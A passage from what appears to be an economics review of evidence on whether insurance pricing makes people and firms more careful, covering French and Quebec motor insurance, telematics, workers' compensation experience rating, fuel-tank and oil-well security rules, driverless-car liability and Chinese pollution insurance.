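The premium increase is the same whether the accident was minor or serious. If the accident cost the insurer €3,000, the driver pays back more than a third of the loss over the five years (a t of 0.36). If someone was badly hurt and the insurer paid €100,000, the driver pays back about 1 per cent. The scale gives drivers a substantial reason to avoid small collisions but very little additional reason to avoid severe ones. It also encourages them to hide minor accidents, because a driver who causes €500 of damage to a neighbour's car would do better to pay the neighbour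 privately than to claim.

### Careless driving or risky drivers

Drivers with more generous insurance often have more accidents. The insurance may have made them careless, but people who know they are likely to have an accident may also buy more cover, which is called adverse selection. If adverse selection were the only cause, withdrawing the extra cover would not change the number of accidents.

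*Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data* (Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet, 2003) used the French scale to distinguish the two. Because the scale multiplies the existing premium, a second accident costs more than the first. The driver in the example would pay an extra €300 in the first year after another accident, compared with €228 if the first accident had never happened. If money affects how people drive, each driver should become less likely to make a claim after having made one. Adverse selection produces the reverse pattern across the whole group, because drivers who have made claims tend to be the risky ones. The paper separated changes in an individual's risk from these lasting differences between people and found no evidence of moral hazard.

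Later research found moral hazard among some French drivers. Dionne, Michaud and Dahchour (2010), in *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection and Learning in Automobile Insurance*, used French survey data for 1995 to 1997, which included accidents not reported to insurers. They also used drivers' choices about whether to buy cover for their own cars. If drivers who had this cover go on to have more accidents, after allowing for lasting differences in risk, that suggests moral hazard.

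They found moral hazard among drivers with less than 15 years' experience and none among more experienced drivers. Among those with less than five years' experience, they also found signs that drivers learn how risky they are from their own accidents and then buy more cover. Experienced drivers may have less to gain from extra effort because their habits are already fixed. Many also pay the lowest premium on the scale, which French insurers do not raise after the first at-fault accident.

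### Penalty points in Quebec

A public insurer, the Société de l'assurance automobile du Québec (SAAQ), provides all cover for injuries on Quebec's roads. It once charged everyone the same, but since December 1992 it has based each two-year premium on the penalty points a driver received for traffic offences in the previous two years. Offences are a more useful signal than accidents because they are more common. In an average year between 1985 and 1996, police recorded about 17 offences per 100 drivers but only 1.4 accidents with injuries.

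*Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2011) studied about 40,000 drivers, or 1 per cent of the insurer's customers, and estimated that the new prices reduced traffic offences by 15 per cent. The unadjusted rate fell by 12.5 per cent, from 17.6 to 15.4 offences per 100 drivers a year. The new prices applied to every driver in the province, so there was no comparison group, and some other change could have contributed to the fall. Police officers may also have given more warnings and fewer tickets once they knew that points would raise a driver's premium.

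The new prices led to fewer recorded offences, and Dionne and Vanasse (1997), in *Une évaluation empirique de la nouvelle tarification de l'assurance automobile*, found that the prices reduced accidents too. They also found that a driver's points over two years were a good predictor of accidents in the next two, which supports using points to set prices.

Quebec suspends the licence of anyone who reaches 15 demerit points within two years (12 before 1990). Pinquet and colleagues found that drivers became more careful as they approached the limit. An insurer cannot compensate a driver for losing the right to drive, so the threat of suspension works even on people with full cover. It also works on reckless drivers who would ignore a higher premium or couldn't afford a fine.

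### Employer-paid cover in Israel

The French and Quebec studies measured how drivers respond to higher premiums. Weisburd (2012), in *Identifying Moral Hazard in Car Insurance Contracts*, compared drivers whose insurance left them with different costs after an accident. A large Israeli company paid for car insurance for its higher-ranking employees but not for others. Both groups drove their own cars, and the employer decided who received the benefit, so dangerous drivers could not choose the more generous cover.

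| | Employer paid | Employee paid |
|---|---|---|
| Number of employees | 755 | 290 |
| Average deductible | $120 | $160 |
| Increase in premium after an accident | None | $80 to $400 |

After allowing for differences between drivers and their cars, Weisburd estimated that lowering the cost of an accident by $100 raised the yearly chance of one by 3.4 to 3.7 percentage points. That is an increase of more than a fifth over the average chance of 16.3 per cent.

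Senior employees may work longer hours and drive home tired, and Weisburd had no data on how far or when they drove. She therefore also compared each group's accidents in its first year of cover with those in later years, assuming that people take time to adjust to their insurance. This comparison gave a larger effect, 6.6 percentage points, but only for newer employees.

The price had more effect on small accidents than on large ones. Weisburd sees this as a sign of moral hazard, since money should matter most when nobody is likely to be hurt. However, the accident data came from the insurer, and people who would pay a higher premium have a reason not to report a small accident. Some of the apparent effect could therefore come from accidents that privately insured drivers did not report. The policies also covered damage to cars, while separate compulsory insurance paid for injuries, so the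 study is better evidence about vehicle damage than about road deaths.

### Drivers who let the insurer watch

All these methods rely on accidents or police tickets, which reveal only a small part of how someone drives. In the 2010s American insurers began offering devices that record driving directly. According to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, nine of the ten largest now run such programmes and typically give an immediate discount of 10 or 15 per cent for joining.

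*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) uses data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016 to study one large insurer's programme. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months. It recorded how far they drove, whether they drove at night, how fast they went and how hard they braked. Participants received a small discount at once, then a further discount or a surcharge at renewal, depending on their driving score.

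Jin and Vasserman compared each monitored driver's claims during the programme with their claims afterwards, and used unmonitored drivers to account for any general trend. Claims were 23 per cent lower during monitoring. Most people had the device for only part of the six months, so the researchers calculated that monitoring for the full period would have reduced claims by about 30 per cent. In later periods, when nobody used the device, claims in the two groups followed the same trend.

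Safer drivers were also more likely to take part. The change in driving explained about 64 per cent of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers in the first six months, and this self-selection explained the rest. The scores still predicted claims in the six months after the device was removed. Drivers who had scored in the best fifth had 60 per cent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and those in the worst fifth had 40 per cent more.

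This is the strongest evidence in motor insurance that an insurer can make drivers more careful by monitoring them. But the 30 per cent figure applies to volunteers, and only 10 to 20 per cent of new customers completed the programme. People who declined may have been less able or less willing to change. The device also beeped at mistakes such as braking too hard, so drivers may have responded to the reminder or to being watched as well as to the money. They drove less safely once monitoring stopped, so a brief inspection would not have achieved a lasting improvement.

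Jin and Vasserman could not test whether monitored drivers are safer than they would be without insurance, because every state in their data required it.

Price is one obstacle to wider use of monitoring. The average renewal discount was about 7 per cent, although people who completed monitoring had 22 per cent fewer claims than others in the following period. The insurer may already have charged some of them less because of their age or record, but it probably kept part of the saving. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would need $93 to offset the nuisance and loss of privacy. They also calculate that forcing the insurer to share its data with competitors would reduce monitoring, because rivals could win over the safe drivers it had paid to find.

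### Crash tests and airbags

Drivers cannot redesign a car's frame, however well insurers monitor them, so insurers had to influence manufacturers, who were not their motor policyholders. An insurer with a tenth of the market that funded a crash test alone would have paid the whole cost and received only about a tenth of the benefit, so insurers shared the expense.

American insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and from the late 1960s it concentrated on research. It crashes new cars into barriers and publishes a rating for each model. A manufacturer with a poor rating risks losing sales, so the tests can lead it to improve a design even if its own insurance premium stays the same.

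Insurers also campaigned for airbags. In 1981 the federal road safety agency cancelled a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. State Farm, the country's largest motor insurer, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not properly justified the cancellation. The agency issued a new rule the following year, and Congress later required airbags in new cars.

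Insurers stood to gain financially from airbags because they paid for many of the injuries that airbags would prevent. Others campaigned too, and carmakers might eventually have fitted airbags anyway as buyers came to value safety. Still, the case is a good counterexample to the sceptics' complaint, which Trout summarises, that insurers fail to coordinate. It also shows insurers seeking a government rule when their own prices could not produce the change they wanted.

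### Cars driven by software

A no-claims discount makes little sense for a passenger who never touches the controls. If software drives the car, the software's developer makes most of the decisions that affect safety, though the owner can still influence maintenance, software updates and where the car goes.

Waymo develops the software for its driverless taxis and operates them in American cities. In a study published at the end of 2024, Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims, 88 per cent fewer than the roughly 78 expected from human drivers, and two injury claims, 92 per cent fewer than the roughly 26 expected. Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate, but even seven would have been 73 per cent below the human figure.

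Liability claims are a useful measure because they leave out many collisions that another driver caused. However, Waymo took part in the research, and the comparison measures how the technology performed, not whether insurance made Waymo more careful. Waymo already has a direct reason to avoid accidents because, as the operator, it could lose money and permission to run its cars.

Responsibility is divided differently when cars are privately owned. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced a policy for Tesla owners that would charge about half as much per mile when Tesla's driver-assistance software was in control. The policy prices the software by its risk and rewards the owner for using it. Tesla benefits only indirectly, if cheaper insurance persuades more people to buy its cars or software. The person in the driver's seat must still supervise, and a discount for every assisted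 mile could encourage them to leave the software on when taking over would be safer.

Britain has a more direct way to make the developer pay. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while legally driving itself, the car's insurer must compensate the victim first. It can then recover the money from anyone else legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. This leaves the task of proving that complicated software was defective to the insurer, which has more money and expertise for it than the victim. The insurer can also limit what it pays an owner who tampered with the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

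How much this rule encourages the developer to improve its software depends on how often insurers recover their money. Suppose an improvement would prevent 200 accidents a year that cost £10,000 each, and insurers recover half of what they pay. The improvement saves £2 million a year, but the developer's share is only £1 million, so it has no direct financial reason to spend £1.5 million a year on the improvement. Insurers save the other £1 million and may eventually pass some of it on to owners in lower premiums. If the developer has product liability insurance, its share may be smaller still. Few cars in Britain can legally drive themselves, so there is little experience of how often insurers will try to recover small claims.

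Experience rating could work much better for a developer than for an individual driver. If one car in 50 has a claim each year, a single owner would wait an average of 50 years for one, while a fleet of 100,000 cars running the same software would produce about 38 a week. An insurer would notice within a few weeks if an update halved that number, much as it can learn from a large employer's injury records. Shared software also creates a risk that ordinary motor insurers rarely face, because a faulty update could make every car in the fleet more dangerous overnight, before any claims revealed the problem.

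## Workers' compensation premiums tied to injury records

A large employer has enough accidents for an insurer to base its premium on its own claims. American insurers have priced workers' compensation this way since the 1910s, longer than any other line of insurance.

Workers' compensation pays for the treatment of people injured at work, replaces part of their wages, and supports the families of those killed. Workers don't have to prove that the employer was at fault, and in return they usually cannot sue the employer, so an accurate injury record is less likely to become evidence for a plaintiff. But as with liability insurance, the insured party controls the danger, someone else gets hurt, and an insurer pays, so moral hazard is possible.

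Nearly everyone studied had insurance, as in the malpractice research, so the studies below compare stronger and weaker links between claims and premiums, not insured and uninsured firms.

### How a firm's claims change its premium

An employer's basic premium is its payroll multiplied by a rate for its industry. The insurer then multiplies that premium by an experience modifier, which is above 1 for firms with worse records than similar firms and below 1 for firms with better ones. The version that the North Carolina Rate Bureau publishes works out as:

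Modifier = (P + W × X + (1 − W) × X₀ + H) ÷ (E + H)

P is the part of each claim below a set amount, called the split point, and it counts in full. X is the part above the split point, and X₀ is what that part would be for an average firm of the same size and type. E is such a firm's expected total loss. W is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with firm size, and H is a stabilising amount that matters most for small firms.

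In a hypothetical example, every injury costs $40,000, the split point is $15,000, and two employers each have twice as many injuries as expected over three years. The small employer has one claim, against an expected 0.5. With W at 0.05 and H at $30,000, its modifier is (15,000 + 1,250 + 11,875 + 30,000) ÷ 50,000, or 1.16. The large employer has 100 claims, against an expected 50. With W at 0.6 and H at $250,000, its modifier is 1.67.

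| Employer | Basic yearly premium | Modifier after the bad record | Extra premium over three years for one more claim | Pass-through (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small for experience rating | $5,000 | 1.00 | $0 | 0 |
| Small | $10,000 | 1.16 | $9,750 | 0.24 |
| Large | $1 million | 1.67 | $40,000 | 1 |

The small firm's premium moves much less because three years of claims are weak evidence of how risky a firm of that size is. Many firms are too small to have a modifier. The California rating bureau's rules set the cut-off at $10,400 of expected losses over three years (WCIRB's *California Workers’ Compensation Experience Rating Plan—1995* (2024)). The three years of claims used to set a premium end 21 months before that premium starts, so even a large firm that becomes safer waits about two years before its premium starts to reflect the change.

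A minor claim can still be expensive for a small firm just above the cut-off. In *Experience Rating Workers’ Compensation Insurance*, Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (2012) calculated that one $3,700 claim could raise such a firm's premiums by $12,000 over three years. That is more than three times the claim (t > 3), so the firm would do better to pay the worker's medical bills itself. Their other figures imply a much smaller penalty. A $10,000 claim gave a modifier of about 1.16, which adds less than $4,000 over three years on an annual premium of $8,000.

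The study also covered firms below the cut-off, where Californian insurers were free to decide how much a past claim should affect premiums. A $10,000 claim raised their premiums by only about 0.5 per cent. For small employers, then, the link between claims and price came from regulation rather than insurers' own efforts to reward safety.

### What happened to claims

If workers already demand higher wages for dangerous jobs, employers pay for the danger through wages, and experience rating might not make workplaces any safer. Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason (2006), in *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs*, point out that this holds only if wages fully reflect the risk. If they don't, tying premiums to claims should encourage prevention.

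*Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* (Ruser, 1985) was an early test of whether experience rating, which ties an employer's premiums to its claims, affects injury rates. It used data on 25 American manufacturing industries from 1972 to 1979. Higher benefits give workers more reason to claim, but also give employers who pay for their own claims more reason to prevent injuries. Ruser therefore expected higher benefits to raise injury rates less in large firms, whose premiums follow their claims more closely. The data supported this for injuries overall, but less clearly for injuries that caused lost workdays. Firm size is a rough measure of experience rating, because large firms also differ from small ones in other ways, such as having specialist safety staff.

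Moore and Viscusi's 1989 paper studied fatal injuries, which are hard for an employer to hide. Campolieti and colleagues list it among the papers that generally support a safety effect, but they warn that some of this early work also had to use firm size in place of a direct measure.

Researchers at the Institute for Work & Health in Toronto have twice graded the evidence by the number, quality and consistency of the studies. In *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms*, Tompa, Trevithick and colleagues (2007) found "moderate evidence" that stronger experience rating reduces injuries and "strong evidence" that government citations and penalties do so at the firms that receive them. In *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*, Tompa, Cullen and McLeod (2012) again rated the evidence "moderate", based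 on six studies of the introduction of experience rating and seven of its strength. A later review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, found no clear evidence that economic incentives work, though it missed some of the studies in the earlier reviews.

British Columbia extended experience rating to almost all employers in 1986 and 1987. A firm's injury record could raise or lower its premium by up to a third. Campolieti and colleagues followed 4,293 firms that had not been rated before. Their preferred estimates, shown below, group firms by industry.

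| Type of claim | Yearly claims per 1,000 workers | Change after experience rating |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care only | 60.5 | −8.3% |
| Short-term disability | 64.4 | −8.5% |
| Long-term disability | 1.3 | +33.3% |
| Death | 0.05 | No significant change |

Long-term disability claims increased by a small number, but they are expensive. At the average costs in the sample, the increase would add about $13,000 a year per 1,000 workers, while the fall in minor claims would save about $10,000. Campolieti and colleagues suspect that the rules contributed to the increase. Only costs paid within 30 months counted against a firm, and the board assessed less than half of the cost of long-term disability in the first three years. An employer could therefore gain by disputing a serious claim until the 30 months ended. Nearly all the firms joined within a year of each other, so other changes in the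 province could also explain part of the pattern.

California offers a better comparison, because firms just below the cut-off for experience rating resemble those just above it. Neuhauser and colleagues estimated that becoming experience-rated reduced injuries and costs by 8 to 16 per cent. The later RAND study estimated that it reduced losses by 6 to 9 per cent, according to WorkCompCentral, a trade publication.

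The rating bureau's 2023 study, *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues), used data up to 2019 to compare 5,309 newly rated firms with 2,644 similar unrated ones. Claims fell by 17 per cent more in the newly rated group. The study's summary presents this as a key finding, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Their second comparison, which is more informative, covers 14,757 firms whose modifier rose from below 1 to above it, by an average of 0.34. Relative to other rated firms, their claims fell by an extra 3 per cent in the first year and 8 per cent by the third. These firms had just had an unusually bad year, and their claims would have dropped afterwards anyway, so the researchers measured the change from the following year. If the bad period lasted longer than a year, it could still account for some of the effect. Averaged over the three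 years, the effect was 8 per cent for medium-sized firms, 5 per cent for large ones and 2 per cent for small ones.

### Preventing injuries and managing claims

In 2004 Ontario substantially strengthened experience rating for all the firms in its main programme. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) followed 21,558 of these firms from 1998 to 2007. After the change, the overall claim rate fell, as did the rates of claims with and without lost working time, permanent impairments, acute injuries, and muscle and joint disorders. Workers also spent fewer days on benefits. But these declines were in line with long-term trends, so stronger experience rating may not have caused all of them.

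The researchers suspected that firms were managing claims as well as preventing injuries, because experience rating was associated with only some outcomes, and only in some periods. Before the paper appeared, Tompa said in Canadian HR Reporter's *Is experience rating hurting prevention efforts?* that claims had shifted from lost-time to no-lost-time claims, with no significant change in the total. The published paper, however, reports a fall in total claims. One possible reason for the difference is that the paper's figure describes the 2004 reform, while the shift may come from comparing firms with stronger and weaker incentives.

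Related research by Tompa makes the suspicion more plausible. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) reports that Ontario firms with more at stake had more denied claims, more claims that reopened once the firm no longer had to pay for them, and more permanent impairments with no recorded time off work. That last finding is odd if the records are accurate. *The Impact of Workers' Compensation Experience Rating on Employer Appeals Activity* (Hyatt and Kralj, 1995) found that experience-rated employers in Ontario were more likely to appeal against claims. Some of those appeals were presumably justified, but winning an appeal does not improve safety.

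A shorter absence can still benefit the worker if the employer offers lighter duties or adapted equipment, and the worker keeps a full wage and stays in touch with colleagues. But a record of no lost time could also come from a supervisor pressing someone to return too early. Peter Smith, who studied this in Ontario, says in the Institute for Work & Health's *Premium rates, work demands play role in whether injuries involve time loss* that there is currently no way of knowing which is happening.

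### Fewer injuries or fewer reports

The number of claims equals the number of injuries multiplied by the share that workers report. If that share falls from 46 to 42 per cent, claims drop by about 9 per cent with no change in the number of injuries. That drop is as large as most of the effects described above.

The average cost of the remaining claims can help distinguish safer workplaces from hidden injuries. Minor injuries are easier to hide than serious ones, so hiding them should raise the average. Neuhauser and colleagues found no such rise in California and concluded that workplaces there had become safer, although shorter absences could have offset a rise. In British Columbia, the average cost of a medical-only claim rose by $41 after 1986, a large increase relative to the sample average of $83. This is consistent with the cheapest claims having disappeared.

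Claim suppression is action by an employer to discourage workers from reporting an injury or claiming benefits. The Institute for Work & Health's *Nature and extent of claim suppression in B.C.’s workers’ compensation system* (2021) describes a survey of 699 people in British Columbia who had been hurt or made ill by their work. Of those who missed at least two days of work, 54 per cent did not claim benefits. Most of them gave reasons that did not suggest suppression: 40 per cent did not know they were entitled to benefits or how to apply, and 36 per cent thought a claim was not worth the trouble. Only 14 per cent mentioned pressure, fear of getting into trouble, or colleagues who worried about losing a bonus.

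The survey put suppression at between 3.7 and 13 per cent of all injured workers, and probably near the lower end. The higher figure counts everyone whose employer threatened them or asked them not to report lost time, even if they claimed anyway. How much of the suppression resulted from experience rating is unknown, because the survey had no comparison group of employers whose premiums ignored claims. Employers face little legal risk for discouraging reports, however. Only four of 927 investigations led to penalties, according to The Tyee's *WorkSafeBC Failures Major Embarrassment Report* (2025).

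A firm can also keep injuries off its record by giving dangerous jobs to workers it does not employ. *Health Equity and Worker Justice in Temporary Staffing*, a study of Illinois, reports that an injury to an agency worker doesn't change the host company's premium, even though the host controls the workplace. Agency workers there have higher injury rates than direct employees. That alone doesn't prove that companies use agencies to protect their premiums, but the host's premium gives it no incentive to protect these workers. In Ontario, advocates for injured workers made the same objection to a 2020 reform that gave claims more weight in premiums (Injured Workers Online's *Experience rating*).

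### Who inside the firm feels the price

The company pays the premium, but supervisors and workers make many of the decisions that cause or prevent injuries. The Institute for Work & Health's *Assessing the Effects of Experience Rating in Ontario* (2005) draws on interviews with 160 managers and employees at 80 firms that had repeatedly received rebates or surcharges. Among the managers, 73 per cent said experience rating encouraged them to make work safer, and most could explain how it worked. Employees generally didn't know about it. The firms' joint safety committees, where managers and workers discuss hazards, often had no connection with the rebates or surcharges.

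The managers' answers may be too favourable, because the public insurer that ran the programme commissioned the study and fewer than half of the invited firms took part. But the Californian results also suggest that firms respond more when the modifier affects decisions outside the finance department. Among construction firms whose modifier rose above 1, claims fell by an extra 15 per cent by the third year. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because some clients refuse bids from contractors with a high modifier, so a builder with a poor record can lose work as well as pay higher premiums.

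Some employers pass the incentive on to workers by paying a bonus when nobody has an accident. This rewards workers for not reporting injuries as well as for avoiding them. In the British Columbia survey, 41 per cent of the employers that workers accused of suppressing claims ran such schemes, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Employers inclined to hide injuries may favour these schemes, but a bonus could also plausibly turn colleagues against someone who reports a bad back. One Ontario manufacturer in the 2005 interviews instead entered workers who reported near misses in prize draws for a free dinner.

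## Compulsory cover for fuel tanks and oil wells

Experience rating works only on an employer that stays in business long enough to pay the higher premium. A petrol station or small oil company can close after a bad accident and leave taxpayers to pay for the cleanup. In theory, compulsory insurance with premiums based on a firm's conduct could make such judgment-proof firms more careful. Researchers can test this prediction using changes in state policy in Michigan and Texas.

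### Hazardous work in small firms

If small firms can escape liability by going bankrupt, dangerous work should tend to move into small firms. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for this pattern in American industries where workers risked diseases that take years to develop. They found that small firms had multiplied most where the hazards were greatest. This shows where the dangerous work went, but because they didn't count illnesses, it doesn't show how carefully firms did that work. Trout cites the study in arguing for compulsory cover for AI developers.

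The same thing happens with old oil and gas wells, which owners are supposed to plug when production stops so that oil, gas and salty water don't escape. Plugging a well and restoring the land costs between $35,000 and $200,000, and $71,000 on average, according to a fact sheet by Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes how wealthy companies sell their dirtiest wells to operators that cannot afford to clean them up. These operators keep unproductive wells running to postpone the expense. Regulators are then lenient with them, because a bankruptcy would leave the state responsible for the wells.

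Even a large firm can be judgment-proof. Diversified Energy, one of the article's examples, had a market value of $1.14 billion and about 68,000 wells. Plugging them all at $35,000 each would cost $2.4 billion, although some wells may cost less to plug.

In theory, however, a firm that expects that an accident would bankrupt it may spend freely on precautions, since it would otherwise lose the money to its victims. Trout notes that this effect matters less when accidents are unlikely.

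### Fuel tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana

Before 1990 nearly all underground fuel tanks in the United States had a single wall of bare steel, which rusts. A small leak typically cost $60,000 to $100,000 to clean up in the early 1990s, and one that reached drinking water could cost far more. Many stations were small businesses that could not have paid for a cleanup, so federal rules issued in 1988 made owners prove that they could. Owners had to buy at least $1 million of cover per leak, join a state fund that offered comparable cover, or, if they were large companies that passed strict financial tests, insure themselves.

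Station owners protested that private cover was scarce and expensive, so many states set up their own funds. These charged a flat fee, typically $100 per tank a year, and raised most of their money from a tax of about one cent per gallon of fuel. An owner with a rusting 30-year-old tank paid the same fee as one with a new fibreglass tank. The funds were supposed to require owners to meet federal technical standards, but officials were reluctant to deny claims, because that could leave a polluted site without money for cleanup.

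By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Indiana's fund stayed solvent and hardly changed. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used this difference to test whether private insurance reduced leaks.

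Private insurers based their prices on the tank's age and construction. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. Another refused to cover a system of bare steel tanks from 1975 without corrosion protection. The prices also affected what owners bought when they replaced a tank. A double-walled model cost up to $3,000 more than a single-walled one, but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value.

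The table shows the number of leaks reported each year per 100 sites with fuel tanks, including sites that had closed.

| State | Cover from mid-1995 | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23 per cent of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this prevented about 3,200 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. This assumes that, without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. If it would instead have fallen by the same percentage, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks and left Michigan's rate about 27 per cent lower than it would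 otherwise have been.

Roughly half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open. Their owners kept the number of tanks over 20 years old constant, while at similar sites in Illinois it rose by 31 per cent. The other half came from sites that closed. Those in Michigan were leakier and closed sooner than those in Illinois, though Michigan did not lose a larger share of its sites.

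As with workplace injuries, concealment might explain some of the fall in reported leaks, but probably not much. Private insurance gave owners more reason to hide a leak, since a past leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 per cent. But hiding one was risky, because the federal penalty was $11,000 a day, inspectors tested the ground whenever an owner removed a tank, and buyers usually tested it before they purchased a site.

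A more serious problem for the comparison is that Michigan had older tanks. Federal rules required every owner to protect old tanks against corrosion by the end of 1998, which could have helped Michigan most because it had more of them. Insurers' prices also encouraged owners to do early what the law would soon require, so some of the gain may only have come sooner than it otherwise would have. Even so, Michigan started with a higher leak rate than Illinois and had a lower one in most years after 1995, including years after the deadline. Yin and colleagues wanted researchers to repeat the comparison in the nine other states that had since closed their funds.

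The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it is strong evidence that pricing by risk beats a flat fee, but it does not show how often uninsured stations would have leaked. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) addresses that question with theory. Like Shavell, it concludes that insurance can lead owners who would escape fines through bankruptcy to take the right amount of care.

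### Oil wells in Texas

Texas oil and gas companies must renew their operating licences every year. A law passed in June 2001 required each company to provide financial security at its first renewal from March 2002 onwards. The state's oil regulator, the Railroad Commission of Texas, accepts a bond, a letter of credit from a bank or a cash deposit. A bond is a surety company's promise to pay the state if the operator fails to plug its wells, and the surety can then demand the money back from the operator. A solvent operator still bears its own cleanup costs, so a bond creates less moral hazard than liability insurance. The price of a bond depends on the operator's ability to pay for environmental damage and on its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

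Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied how the rule affected the industry and found that small companies left in large numbers. The table uses figures from the paper's online appendix for companies that were already producing before 1997.

| Companies by size | Approximate yearly revenue | Left in the year before the rule | Left in its first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | Under $27,000 | 16.5% | 28.3% |
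| Second fifth | $27,000–$86,000 | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | $86,000–$251,000 | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | $251,000–$1.05 million | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | Over $1.05 million | 7.0% | 7.1% |

A company in the smallest group earned less in a year than the cost of plugging one well at the low end of the federal range.

Pollution fell too. Regulators call a well an orphan if nobody solvent is left to plug it. Among the smallest 80 per cent of companies, those that went out of business before the rule left about nine orphan wells for every 100 leases they operated, compared with about three for those that went out of business once every company had to have security. Small companies' violations of water protection rules fell by about a third, while large companies' violations barely changed.

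Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69 per cent per active drilling rig, or by 51 per cent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. This evidence is weaker because the figures cover the whole state, so they cannot show whether small companies were responsible for the improvement, and because the comparison starts when the law passed, nine months before any company needed security under it. Boomhower found that the other changes Texas made to its oil and gas rules at the time were mostly procedural.

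The rule reduced production only slightly. Output at the smallest 80 per cent of companies fell by about 5 per cent when the requirement took effect for them, and many of them sold leases. Among the smallest 60 per cent, 15.6 per cent of leases were transferred that year, compared with 9 per cent in the surrounding years. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The wells that stopped producing tended to be expensive, and their harm to society may have exceeded their value.

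Boomhower's results do not show exactly how much of the improvement came from companies leaving and how much from greater care. According to the American Economic Association, the companies with the worst records left and the small ones that remained improved their practices. The number of orphan wells could have fallen because a company with a bond has more reason to plug its wells before it closes, or because the companies least likely to plug theirs had already gone. The cause makes no difference to the people who live near the wells, but a rule that works mainly by removing firms is more like a licence than an incentive, and it would achieve less in an industry where every firm could obtain cover.

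Because Texas accepts cash, its rule is partly a minimum asset requirement. Trout reports that theorists disagree about whether such requirements work better than compulsory insurance. Asset requirements may suit firms that can mainly affect how likely an accident is, while insurance may suit firms that can mainly affect how severe it is.

The rule did not solve the problem permanently. Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells in April 2026, 37 per cent more than a year earlier, and Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) attributes the increase to the sale of ageing wells to ever smaller companies. The amount of security matters as much as the requirement to have it. On federal land, an operator can cover all its wells in one state with a minimum bond of $500,000, which would plug seven wells at the average cost of $71,000 each. An operator with 100 wells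 would face a bill of $7.1 million, but if it had no other assets, it could lose no more than the bond.

States have begun to respond. Utah now requires larger bonds from companies with many low-producing wells, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). From September 2027, Texas regulators must enforce a rule requiring companies to plug wells that have been inactive for at least 15 years (The Texas Tribune, *Texas oil companies face new deadlines to plug inactive wells*, 2025).

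### Pollution insurance in China

Chinese studies of environmental liability insurance reach conflicting results. In *New evidence of moral hazard*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022) used differences in when insurance policies reached different parts of China, and found that firms put significantly less effort into treating water pollution once the insurance arrived.

Cassidy, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, studied Shenzhen, which required electroplating and circuit board manufacturers to buy cover. Violations at these firms fell by 0.48 per firm a year, or 72 per cent, relative to other industries and a neighbouring city that had no such rule. Only about half of the firms bought insurance, and those that did had about 0.09 more violations a year than those that didn't. The researchers think moral hazard is a likelier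 reason for this gap than dirtier firms choosing to insure, though they call the evidence suggestive.

The uninsured firms also improved. The published version, *Pollution liability insurance and corporate environmental compliance in China* (2026), suggests that they expected to buy cover eventually and knew that their violations would affect the price. They may also have expected closer inspection once the city had put them on a list. The Paulson Institute's *Shenzhen Establishes Pilot for Mandatory Environmental Pollution Liability Insurance* reports that the city named 1,066 companies in ten industries.

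The two results may both be right, partly because they measure different things. For example, a firm can spend less on treating its waste water without exceeding a legal limit. A third study, *Environmental pollution liability insurance pilot policy and enterprise green transformation*, reports that a pilot scheme begun in 2008 made listed companies greener, but "green transformation" does not measure harm.

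The insurance also differed from American tank cover in ways that could weaken firms' incentive to take care. China has no national requirement to buy it. Some government policies require firms in high-risk industries to buy it, other firms may choose, and local governments subsidise premiums, according to Chambers and Partners' *Environmental Law 2025* (2025). Insurance cannot increase what solvent firms that buy it voluntarily stand to lose, and a subsidy that pays half of every premium also halves what a firm saves on premiums by reducing its risk.

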